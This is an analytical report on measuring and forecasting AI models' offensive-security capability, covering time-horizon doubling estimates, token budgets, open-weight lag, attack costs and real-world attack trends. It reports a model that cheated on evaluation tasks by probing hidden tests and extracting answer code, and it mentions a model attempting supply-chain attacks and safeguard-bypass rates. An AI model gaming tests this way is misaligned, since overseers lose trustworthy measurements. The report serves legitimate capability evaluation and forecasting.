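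Self-training took 7.1 of the 8 hours. The model attempted each of 54 separate practice tasks once, and the team fine-tuned it on the 33 successful trajectories. Five passes through this data improved results on the test tasks regardless of how many attempts the model had at each, but ten passes made its attempts more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

If a target allows only one attempt, the attacker can still give the agent more rounds. In this experiment, adding rounds stopped helping at 40, partly because the agent tended to get stuck repeating one command. The 2025 experiment tested a small model on 36 easy tasks, so the size of the gains won't carry over to current models. The level of spending will carry over, since a few dollars now buys an attempt of tens of millions of tokens.

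### Training changes what tokens are worth

If training and test-time compute simply added up, a success rate R would have the form

R(C, N) = f(C) + g(N)

with C for training compute and N for tokens per attempt. More training would then lift the whole token curve by the same amount and leave its slope unchanged. Evidence from several sources contradicts this, and it does so in both directions.

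Training can help agents make better use of long budgets. The steeper curves of newer models suggest this, as do results from long attempts. One agent stalled after 40 rounds in 2025, but AISI and Irregular found that later models still gained from very long attempts, which ran to 1,000 turns in Irregular's tests. RL is a likely cause. When an attempt succeeds only because the agent noticed a mistake and changed course, the reward reinforces the recovery as well as the final step. An agent that learns to recover this way can still make progress on its thousandth step. But releases also differ in pretraining, and AISI and Irregular say they can't precisely separate the model's contribution from the harness's. A harness that summarises old context, as theirs did, also helps make long attempts possible.

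Training can also substitute for extra tokens. In the *Mastermind* experiment, the trained planner's advantage on the first attempt had largely disappeared after eight attempts without notes, so the agent would have found most of what the planner had learned by trying again. Training that makes a model's attempts more alike, as Wei and colleagues saw after ten passes, can raise single-attempt scores but reduce the gain from repeated attempts.

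MIRI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 (10^1.4) times as much inference compute to perform as well. This factor varies with the task. Larger models gain more capability per token on harder, longer tasks, while smaller models benefit more on easier ones. MIRI also finds that performance plateaus in every release period, after which more inference compute no longer makes up for less training compute. For a 20-hour attack, a factor of 25 is therefore probably too low.

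Because the slopes differ, two models' curves can cross. In the privilege-escalation experiment at TU Wien, the small RL-trained model was ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 after five rounds but behind it after 20, so their ranking depended on how many rounds were allowed.

Scaling laws fitted to training also depend on the token budget per attempt. If a developer tests every checkpoint of an RL run with 2 million tokens per attempt, the fitted ceiling applies only to that budget, and may be far below what the model could do with 50 million. To learn how training and tokens per attempt combine, the developer would have to test each checkpoint at several budgets and fit success as a function of both. Nobody appears to have published such measurements for security tasks.

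Many scores are reported without a token budget, so they can't be placed on any of these curves. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources on the tests in their study, from benchmark papers to developers' announcements, and 42 gave no token limit.

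## The trend across model releases

A percentage score is a poor way to follow progress over several years, because a test that the earliest models fail completely may be too easy for the latest ones. The time horizon avoids this problem by measuring the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR developed the method for software tasks, and AISI and Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, have since applied it to offensive security.

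### From task times to a doubling time

The testers start by finding out how long each task takes a human expert. They then run a model on every task and fit a curve to the results:

p / (1 − p) = (H / t)^β

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the model's probability of completing it, and H and β are fitted constants. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, p follows a falling S-shaped (logistic) curve. At t = H the odds of success are 1, so H is the 50% horizon. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, which the model reaches on tasks of length H / 4^(1/β). With a larger β, success drops more sharply as tasks get longer.

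Suppose that testers have tasks of five lengths and run each of three invented models 30 times at each length:

| Successes out of 30 | 4 min | 8 min | 16 min | 32 min | 64 min | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model released in January | 24 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 16 min | 4 min |
| Model released in July | 27 | 24 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 32 min | 8 min |
| Model released the next January | 28 | 27 | 24 | 20 | 15 | 64 min | 16 min |

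Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success roughly halve, so β is about 1. The 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 15 times out of 30, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 24 times out of 30.

The last step is to fit an exponential curve to the horizons and release dates:

log₂ H = a + m / D

where m is the number of months since the first release and D is the doubling time. In the example D is 6 months. Over a year the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/D), which is 4 here.

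The two horizons in the example grow at the same pace only because β stays the same. If β rose from 0.5 to 1 between two models, the 80% horizon would grow four times as much as the 50% horizon. A doubling time estimated for one horizon therefore may not apply to the other.

Human time is also only a rough measure of difficulty. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do whatever an expert does in an hour.

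### The published estimates

An early estimate from mid-2025 put the doubling time for security tasks at about 5 months and the best models' 50% horizon at 6 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for both the 50% and 80% horizons. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months for the 80% horizon.

The Lyptus study followed in spring 2026. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, it used 291 tasks ranging from short terminal commands to Cybench and CyberGym, and ten offensive-security professionals calibrated the time estimates. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months for frontier models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The two newest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

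| Estimate | Releases covered | Horizon | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | – | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

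A difference of a few months in doubling time has a large effect within two years. In that time, a horizon that doubles every 8 months becomes 8 times as long, and one that doubles every 4.7 months becomes 34 times as long.

Lyptus's two doubling times come from the same study with different start dates and differ by a factor of 1.7, so either progress accelerated or the early models don't belong on the same trend line. The evidence from before 2024 is very thin, since Lyptus tested only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 from those years. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives GPT-2's horizon as 30 seconds, while the mid-2025 trend, which also starts in 2019, implies about 0.03 seconds. Long-run doubling times therefore depend heavily on how testers time tasks that an expert finishes almost at once, and these tasks have little to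 do with hacking a network. The figures that start in 2024 are more useful and closer together.

AISI's revision of its estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 is surprisingly large for three months of new releases. If both estimates started from September 2024 and matched the total growth up to their own dates, the November estimate would imply 1.75 doublings in 14 months, and the February estimate 3.6 doublings in 17 months. The horizon would then have more than tripled in the three months between. That may be partly what happened, because Lyptus also found the newest models above its trend. But AISI may have started the February fit from a later date, which would shorten the doubling time, as it did in Lyptus's data.

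### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Both of AISI's estimates predate Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which substantially exceeded them. AISI puts the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings. If Sonnet 4.5 was close to the trend, a doubling time of 4.7 months would have brought models to an eight-hour horizon in about August 2027. AISI's suite has six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

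AISI can't say how far above the trend the two models are, because its longest task takes 12 hours. In the invented example, a fourth model released six months after the third and on the same trend would have a 50% horizon of 128 minutes. It would succeed in about 20 of 30 attempts at the longest tasks, so testers would have to extend the fitted curve beyond their measurements to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With Mythos Preview even this extrapolation is difficult, because its success rate barely falls as tasks get longer and almost any β fits the results.

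AISI calculates its error bars by bootstrapping, recalculating the horizon a thousand times from random resamples of the tasks and attempts. When a model has completed every long task, no resample can include a failure on one, so the data barely limit how high the horizon could be. The lower limit isn't very firm either. If Mythos Preview could reliably complete only 61% of all eight-hour security tasks, it would still have a 5% chance of being able to complete all six in the suite.

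The easier parts of Lyptus's suite are saturated too. In a newsletter that tracks benchmark records, Doroshenko lists Opus 4.6 at 100% on InterCode-CTF and GPT-5.3 Codex at 100% on NL2Bash, a test of terminal commands. Only the longest tasks still help much in estimating the horizon of the newest models.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates the size of the jump by another method. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index, so that new, harder tests can distinguish between models after old ones saturate. It also corrected for impossible tasks. For ExploitGym, it set the highest achievable score at 65%, because the benchmark's developers estimated that 60% to 70% of its bugs allow the required attack.

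On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a 7-month lead would correspond to a horizon 2.8 times as long as the trend predicts, or 1.6 to 6.8 times across the 90% interval. The Mythos Preview results are for the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. The earlier checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5.

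The index supports AISI's conclusion that Mythos Preview exceeded the trend, but it isn't independent evidence, because Epoch AI included AISI's puzzles and ranges among its benchmarks, along with some of Lyptus's results. It also can't show whether the two models mark an isolated jump or a faster trend, which AISI left open. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that the UK government assesses the doubling time at four months, which would mean eightfold growth in a year. AISI's post gives no four-month figure for security tasks.

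No organisation appears to have published a time horizon for security tasks since May 2026. The results in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) come from the Zero Energy range, and success on a single network can't be converted into a horizon. Estimating horizons again would require much longer tasks. Timing three experts on each of 20 40-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours of skilled work, and the same number of tasks would take twice as many hours after each further doubling of the horizon.

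### Errors in the human times

Most of the human times in AISI's suite are estimates, and even the six longest tasks have few timed attempts. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If every task's recorded time were twice its true time, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same.

An error that grows with task length does change the doubling time. Suppose that the estimated time is related to the true time by

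t(estimated) = c × t(true)^k

The logarithm of the estimated horizon then grows k times as fast as that of the true horizon, so the true doubling time is k times the estimated one. If estimators are right about one-minute tasks but believe that a 25-hour task takes 12 hours, k is about 0.9, and AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months would really be 4.2. If the task they believe takes 12 hours takes only 6.6, k is 1.1 and the true doubling time is 5.2 months. An error of about a factor of two on the longest tasks therefore changes the doubling time by only about half a month.

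The horizon is much less certain than its growth. With a 5-month doubling time, the 6-minute horizon from mid-2025 would have grown to about 20 minutes by February 2026, roughly a tenth of what Lyptus measured. Some of this gap probably comes from differences in the human completion times used. The mid-2025 estimate put InterCode-CTF tasks at 10 seconds to 10 minutes, while a summary titled *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives 4.5 to 41.3 minutes for those in Lyptus's suite. The mid-2025 tests also allowed at most 25 tool calls per attempt, which would have limited the models on long tasks.

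### Few models

A trend line fitted to a handful of models could depend on one of them, so AISI left out each model in turn and refitted the line to the rest. The doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. This is good evidence that no single release produced the trend, but it doesn't test for errors that affect every model, such as wrong human times or an unusual choice of tasks.

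The choice of models adds further uncertainty, because AISI fits its curve only to the most capable models at each date. Models that score above their true ability by luck are more likely to be included, which tends to make the horizons too long. This would also distort the doubling time if luck affected recent models more, whose horizons depend on the few long tasks.

From METR's results, AISI calculates that the 80% horizon on software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. The agreement with AISI's cyber results suggests that the fast growth isn't peculiar to AISI's puzzles. It is weaker evidence for the method itself, since both organisations tested many of the same models and measured difficulty by human time.

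### Token caps

AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple harness. It says that without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate horizons. The published figures therefore understate what the models can do with a larger token budget.

Lyptus found that raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens per task lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, The Decoder reports. That is a factor of 3.4, or 1.8 doublings, which would take about ten months of new releases at 5.7 months per doubling.

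The 10.5-hour figure probably overstates what the extra tokens alone contributed. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. Those tasks got a second attempt as well as a larger budget, while earlier successes could not turn into failures. If β is 1 and attempts are independent, a second attempt with the same 2 million tokens would raise the horizon from 3.1 hours to about 7.5. The true effect of a second attempt is probably smaller, since a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. Rerunning the failures with the original budget would show how much of the gain came from the second attempt. The 10.5-hour figure is also an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes only about 6.8 hours.

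A token cap that shortened every model's horizon by the same factor would leave the doubling time unchanged. But a cap slows measured growth if newer models would gain more from extra tokens than older ones, as they did in AISI's tests of different budgets. If a larger budget did nothing for the models of early 2024, and its benefit rose steadily until it multiplied GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon by 3.4, Lyptus's doubling time since 2024 would fall from 5.7 months to about 4. The Lyptus researchers concluded that they were probably underestimating the rate of progress.

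### When models break the rules of the test

The most recent horizon estimate for a leading model comes from software tasks. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends on how the testers score such attempts:

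| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At 4.2 months per doubling, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as 19 months of progress. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removes all the data for several of the long tasks that the estimate most depends on.

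Security horizons are exposed to the same problem, and the right scoring is less obvious there, since an unintended break-in still takes offensive skill.

### Why release dates don't give a law of training

A doubling time describes how fast horizons have grown, without explaining the growth, because several inputs change from one release to the next. If pretraining, post-training, harnesses and token budgets each add their own number of doublings per year, the trend reveals only the total:

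12 / D = g(pretraining) + g(post-training) + g(harness) + g(tokens)

With D = 4.7 months, the total is 2.55 doublings a year, and countless combinations add up to that.

AISI's fixed harness and token cap keep the last two terms out of the measured trend, which is an advantage over comparing developers' own announcements. They can't separate pretraining from post-training, because both change the model. They also don't remove every effect of tokens, since a model that uses fewer tokens per step gets further before it reaches the cap. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newest model needed only about 40% as many output tokens as models from a year earlier on the same puzzles, which is roughly like giving it 2.5 times the budget. If horizons respond to the budget as strongly as Lyptus's result suggests, this efficiency alone could account for about one doubling of the horizon in that year,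 though probably less, because Lyptus's figure includes the effect of second attempts.

Memorization could also explain part of the increase in horizons that Lyptus found. Lyptus's suite includes public benchmarks, and newer models have later training data, which is more likely to contain solutions to those tasks.

In a controlled experiment, a developer could use the same method to test saved checkpoints from a single RL run, keeping the harness and token budget fixed, and plot log horizon against log training compute. The slope would give the number of horizon doublings per doubling of compute, the quantity a scaling law for training has to predict.

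How much post-training and pretraining each contribute matters once one of them stops improving. Suppose post-training contributes 2 of the 2.55 doublings a year and pretraining 0.55. If developers then ran out of useful practice tasks and post-training stopped improving, growth would fall from 5.9 times a year to about 1.5. If the contributions were reversed, growth would fall only to 4 times a year. Both cases fit the record of past releases equally well.

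## Forecasting offensive capability from these trends

Researchers and officials use these trends to forecast how well the next model will do on an existing test, when a model will first manage a harder kind of task (such as breaking into a hardened network), and how much real attacks will change. Commentators often treat evidence for one of these forecasts as evidence for another, for instance by citing a higher benchmark score as a sign that attacks will rise.

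| Forecast | Relations that bear on it | What those relations omit |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Sigmoids in release date or general ability; success against token budget | Changes in harness, the test's true ceiling |
| Date | Time-horizon doubling; the delay from added realism; the lag of open-weight models | Single obstacles that stop every model |
| Attacks | Cost per success and the open-weight lag, both indirectly | Attackers' choices and defenders' responses |

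### The next score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published a forecast in February 2025 that is specific enough to check. They started from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and the results give each model an Elo rating. The method has two steps:

E = ct + d

log( p / (1 − p) ) = eE + f

Here t is a model's release date, E its rating and p its benchmark score. The team fitted the first line to the best models at each date and the second to all models. Together, the two lines imply that the log-odds of success rise steadily with time. In tests on past data from six general benchmarks, the method's typical error was 9.5 percentage points, though some tests involved forecasts only two months ahead.

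The method predicted Cybench scores for January 2026 of 55% with a simple harness and 66% with the best public ones. The team expected scores with the best harnesses to reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval for that date of April 2026 to April 2029.

Models reached that level sooner. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measured 73.5% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic measured 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 100% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because its infrastructure couldn't support the rest. Counting the five missing tasks as failures would lower its models' scores to 78% and 87.5%.

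The January forecast was 12 to 23 points too low. The team's two predictions for the best harnesses imply that the odds of success double about every five months, so Opus 4.5 was six to twelve months ahead of the forecast. Opus 4.6 passed 90% ten months before the central estimate and two months before the forecast interval began, unless the missing tasks would have put its score just below that level.

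Differences between harnesses make this comparison less reliable. TakeoverBench, a site that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists Claude Opus 4 at 38% on Cybench, while CAISI measured 46.9% for the same model. That 8.9-point gap is larger than the 7.5 points by which GPT-5 beat the forecast.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low. Most models in their data had improved through pretraining, and OpenAI's o1 had only recently shown that developers could also train models to make better use of inference compute. The Elo step may have added to the error, because training on security tasks can raise a model's Cybench score without making users like its answers more.

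Even if we knew exactly how much the next model would improve on one test, we could not reliably predict its improvement on another. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on real software and devices (FrontierCyber) and on multi-stage operations (CyScenarioBench). The last row repeats OpenAI's ExploitGym results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5 |
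| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 |

A forecaster who applied the ExploitGym gain to the easy FrontierCyber challenges would have predicted 22% instead of the actual 63%. Neither model solved any challenges in Elite, FrontierCyber's top category, so forecasters cannot estimate a rate of improvement from those results.

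### When a harder task will fall

A forecast of when models will pass a test is most useful while every model still fails it, but that is also when there is the least data to forecast from. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. Those scores gave no trend to extrapolate, yet closed models began to solve parts of the benchmark a few months later, and by September GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%.

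Partial progress gives a forecaster something to fit, but it can mislead too. On "The Last Ones", with 10 million tokens per attempt, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 over 18 months, or 0.45 steps a month. At that pace, a model released two months after Opus 4.6 should have gained about one step. Mythos Preview gained six and completed the range. (Its results are for 100 million tokens, where the earlier trend was probably steeper, though AISI's published averages don't show by how much.)

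Time horizons avoid the problem of zeros because the same suite contains easy and hard tasks. AISI published only doubling times, not dates, but its February 2026 estimate implied an eight-hour horizon by about August 2027, and its slower November 2025 estimate implied one by about December 2028. Mythos Preview may have reached eight hours in April 2026, 16 months before the earlier date. The model was about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's broader index, so 16 months is probably near the top of the plausible error for the faster rate.

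AI agents also solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, much sooner than the institute's chief executive had expected. The forecast included no date, so the size of the error can't be calculated.

| Forecast | Expected | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Cybench score in January 2026 | 66% | 78% to 89% | 12 to 23 points too low |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | About February 2026 | About 10 months too late |
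| Eight-hour horizon, at AISI's February rate | August 2027 | Possibly April 2026 | Up to 16 months too late |
| First model to solve Zero Energy | "A lot longer" | First tests of the Astra models | Too late, by an unknown amount |

All four errors are in the same direction, but they aren't independent evidence, because they cover much the same period and one burst of fast progress could have produced them all. People also tend to report dramatic forecasting failures more often than forecasts that came true. A forecaster could reasonably make the predicted dates some months earlier, but widening the range of dates seems better supported than assuming every future model will also beat the trend.

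Test designers face the same problem. Zero Energy took five months to build, about as long as the frontier horizon takes to double (4.7 months). A range just out of reach when its designers start work may be within reach when they finish. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents built by Armadin, a security testing company, beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

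### The lag of open-weight models

Another date to forecast is when open-weight models, which anyone can download, will gain a capability that closed models already have. To estimate this lag in July 2026, AISI matched each open-weight model with the closed model that performed most like it and compared their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

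| Open-weight model | Tests | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Single-skill tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Single-skill tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Three new ranges | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months |

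The last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released its weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 appeared. The July estimate, applied to Mythos 5, would have predicted an open-weight equivalent between October 2026 and January 2027. This forecast held, unlike the four above, perhaps because it only assumes that open-weight developers follow the frontier at a steady lag, however fast the frontier moves.

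A match on a range is an imprecise measure, however. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on the Doing Life range, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 finished two. With so few attempts, the true completion rates could easily differ by 20 points or more in either direction.

The lag also depends on the test. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, from July 2026, averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones", according to NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 in February, which implies a lag of about five months. But Kimi K3 completed the whole range only three months after the first closed model did, TechInformed reports. On exploit development it scored 32.2%, far below the 76.2% average for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study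 shows*).

Zero Energy can test whether the lag will hold. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, completed it, but Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did not. An open-weight model would complete it between January and April 2027 if the lag is 4 to 7 months, or between March and July if it is the older 6 to 10 months. If open-weight models match GPT-6 Astra on easier ranges by then but still fail Zero Energy, an obstacle specific to that network would be a likelier explanation than a general slowdown.

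The lag compares what models can do without safeguards, so it doesn't account for those on closed models. The developer of a closed model can monitor use, block suspicious requests, ban accounts, fix weaknesses in its safeguards or withdraw the model. None of this works on a copy that someone runs privately, and AISI notes that users can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

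In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten requests would give a 59% chance of at least one success. The developer's ability to notice repeated attempts and close the account is therefore an important part of the protection, and it is lost when the weights are public.

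Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried to limit the model by cutting hacking data from its training before releasing the weights. The model refused no tasks when AISI tested it through Moonshot's own service. Nobody outside the company can tell how much skill the cut removed without a version trained on the full data, but the model evidently kept enough to match a leading closed model from June.

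### What a successful attack costs

A model that can break into a network for $100,000 and one that can do it for $100 get the same score on a range. Cost therefore needs its own forecast. Constantin gives AISI's figures for successful runs on Zero Energy:

| | GPT-6 Astra, median | GPT-6.2 Astra, median | GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours | 5.3 hours |
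| Model usage | $429 | $168 | About $50 |
| Cost per hour | $10 | $11 | $9 |

The median cost fell by 61% between two models that OpenAI released about two months apart. The cost per hour hardly changed, so nearly all the saving came from the newer model finishing sooner. This suggests that further savings depend on how efficiently models work, as well as on the price of computing. But results from two models from one developer on one network are too limited to predict how fast costs will fall.

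The fall in cost matters more to an attacker with many small targets. If every target were like Zero Energy and every run succeeded, $10,000 would pay for about 23 runs at the older median of $429 and 60 at the newer one. For an attacker who wants a particular company's research, $429 was already trivial, and getting a model with its safeguards off is probably harder.

An attacker has to pay for failed runs as well as successful ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts the cost of a successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro at about $42. The model succeeded three times in ten on Doing Life, a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and signed traffic. If failed runs there cost as much as successful ones, an attacker would spend about $140 per success.

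Open-weight models can be far cheaper per attempt. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token range run would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, or about 71 times as much. In *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026), Albert Ziegler of XBOW, which builds AI penetration testers, says that cheaper models given more time can now overtake expensive ones, whereas half a year earlier an open model would get lost on a long task. This applies only to tasks where the cheaper model has some chance of success. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on "The Last Ones" than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and repeated runs don't help if they all stall at the same step.

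### From test results to attacks

The number of successful attacks depends on at least three quantities:

successful attacks = N × k × P

N is the number of people who have a capable model and want to attack someone, k is the number of targets each of them tries, and P is the chance of success against a target with its real-world defenses. The open-weight lag affects N, though no scaling law predicts how many people will want to attack. Cost affects k. Cyber ranges provide evidence about P, but mostly from tests without defenders.

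RAND, a US research institute, studied how much skill an attacker still needs. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) first gave people eight hours to solve CTF challenges with the leading chatbots of August 2025. Both novices and technically skilled participants almost never solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots gave no statistically significant help. The team then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

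The rise from almost no successes to complete success in eight months is striking, but the second test included no novices. The researchers operated the agent themselves, so the conclusion that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same is a reasonable but untested inference. The later models were also stronger and worked as agents instead of giving advice in a chat, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two changes. The challenges had no defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues say that tests of offence alone leave out what AI does for defence.

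Early evidence from outside the tests suggests how much that omission could matter. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks.

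The pattern was the same in November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel's developers had patched more than a thousand in a month. The British agency credits AI with helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

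A flaw remains exploitable on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch, so more patches don't necessarily mean fewer openings for attackers. If the number of known vulnerabilities doubled and attackers kept exploiting the same share of them, the number exploited would double. Evidence of exploitation can also emerge long after a vulnerability becomes public, so a rise in exploitation could begin before anyone sees it. The number of exploited vulnerabilities also doesn't measure the number of attacks, because attackers can use one flaw for a single break-in or for thousands.

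Forecasters have underestimated how well models do on tests, but the increase in attacks that many expect from this has been slower to appear. One reason for this gap is that AISI switches off safeguards and its ranges have no staff to respond to alerts. Another is that a real attacker also has to choose a victim, avoid arrest and make money from the break-in. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but will not change their goals. Test scores can therefore greatly overstate near-term harm.

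The same scores can still understate capability. AISI's July comparison allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on single-skill tasks, but the newest models' scores are still rising at 50 million. Most tests also run one agent at a time. Johnson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, while a group that shared information found 266. The group used about 27 million tokens and the separate agents 6.5 million, so the group needed about a third as many tokens per vulnerability. An attacker with a larger budget and a better harness than the testers could get more out of the same model.

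These two readings are compatible because one is about actual attacks and the other is about what a model could do for a determined attacker. The lack of a surge in attacks by November is weak evidence about next year, because the strongest models became available only recently and the closed ones have safeguards. But it does count against forecasting a rise in attacks directly from a rise in benchmark scores.

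Defenders can use the same models, but perhaps less freely. Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the British agency, argued in September that this imbalance would probably increase AI-enabled attacks. One reason to agree is that a mistake by a defending agent can damage the network it protects. In tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, some defending agents stopped the attacker by blocking all traffic, which no working company could tolerate. Finding and repairing bugs before release is less likely to cause such damage, which may be why patching has risen first.

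Official forecasts of cyberattacks are hard to check. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. The first forecast has a clear deadline, but neither gives a number of attacks, so almost any outcome other than complete calm could count as a success. A forecast would be more useful if it were easier to prove wrong, for example one predicting that the number of confirmed AI-assisted intrusions at British companies will double by the end of 2027.

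### Thresholds and official advice

Developers and governments have to act before such questions are settled. OpenAI rates its models' cyber capability and ties safeguards to the rating. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra was the first to be rated "Critical". The model had found exploitable, previously unknown vulnerabilities in browsers and operating systems on its own. OpenAI monitors its entire trajectories, including its reasoning, and required an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use.

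OpenAI made this decision in September on mixed evidence. Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. AISI's results on Zero Energy, which AISI says support the rating, came out in December. If OpenAI had waited for an outside test of that difficulty, the model would have been in use for more than two months without the safeguards the rating called for. A threshold therefore works better when the developer prepares for it early. If safeguards take six months to build and a capability can arrive ten months before its forecast date, as past forecasts suggest, work would need to start about sixteen months before that date.

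The US government has also tried to build tests into its decisions, giving federal agencies until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models. Secret tests are less likely to leak into training data, but outside researchers can't use the results to check forecasts.

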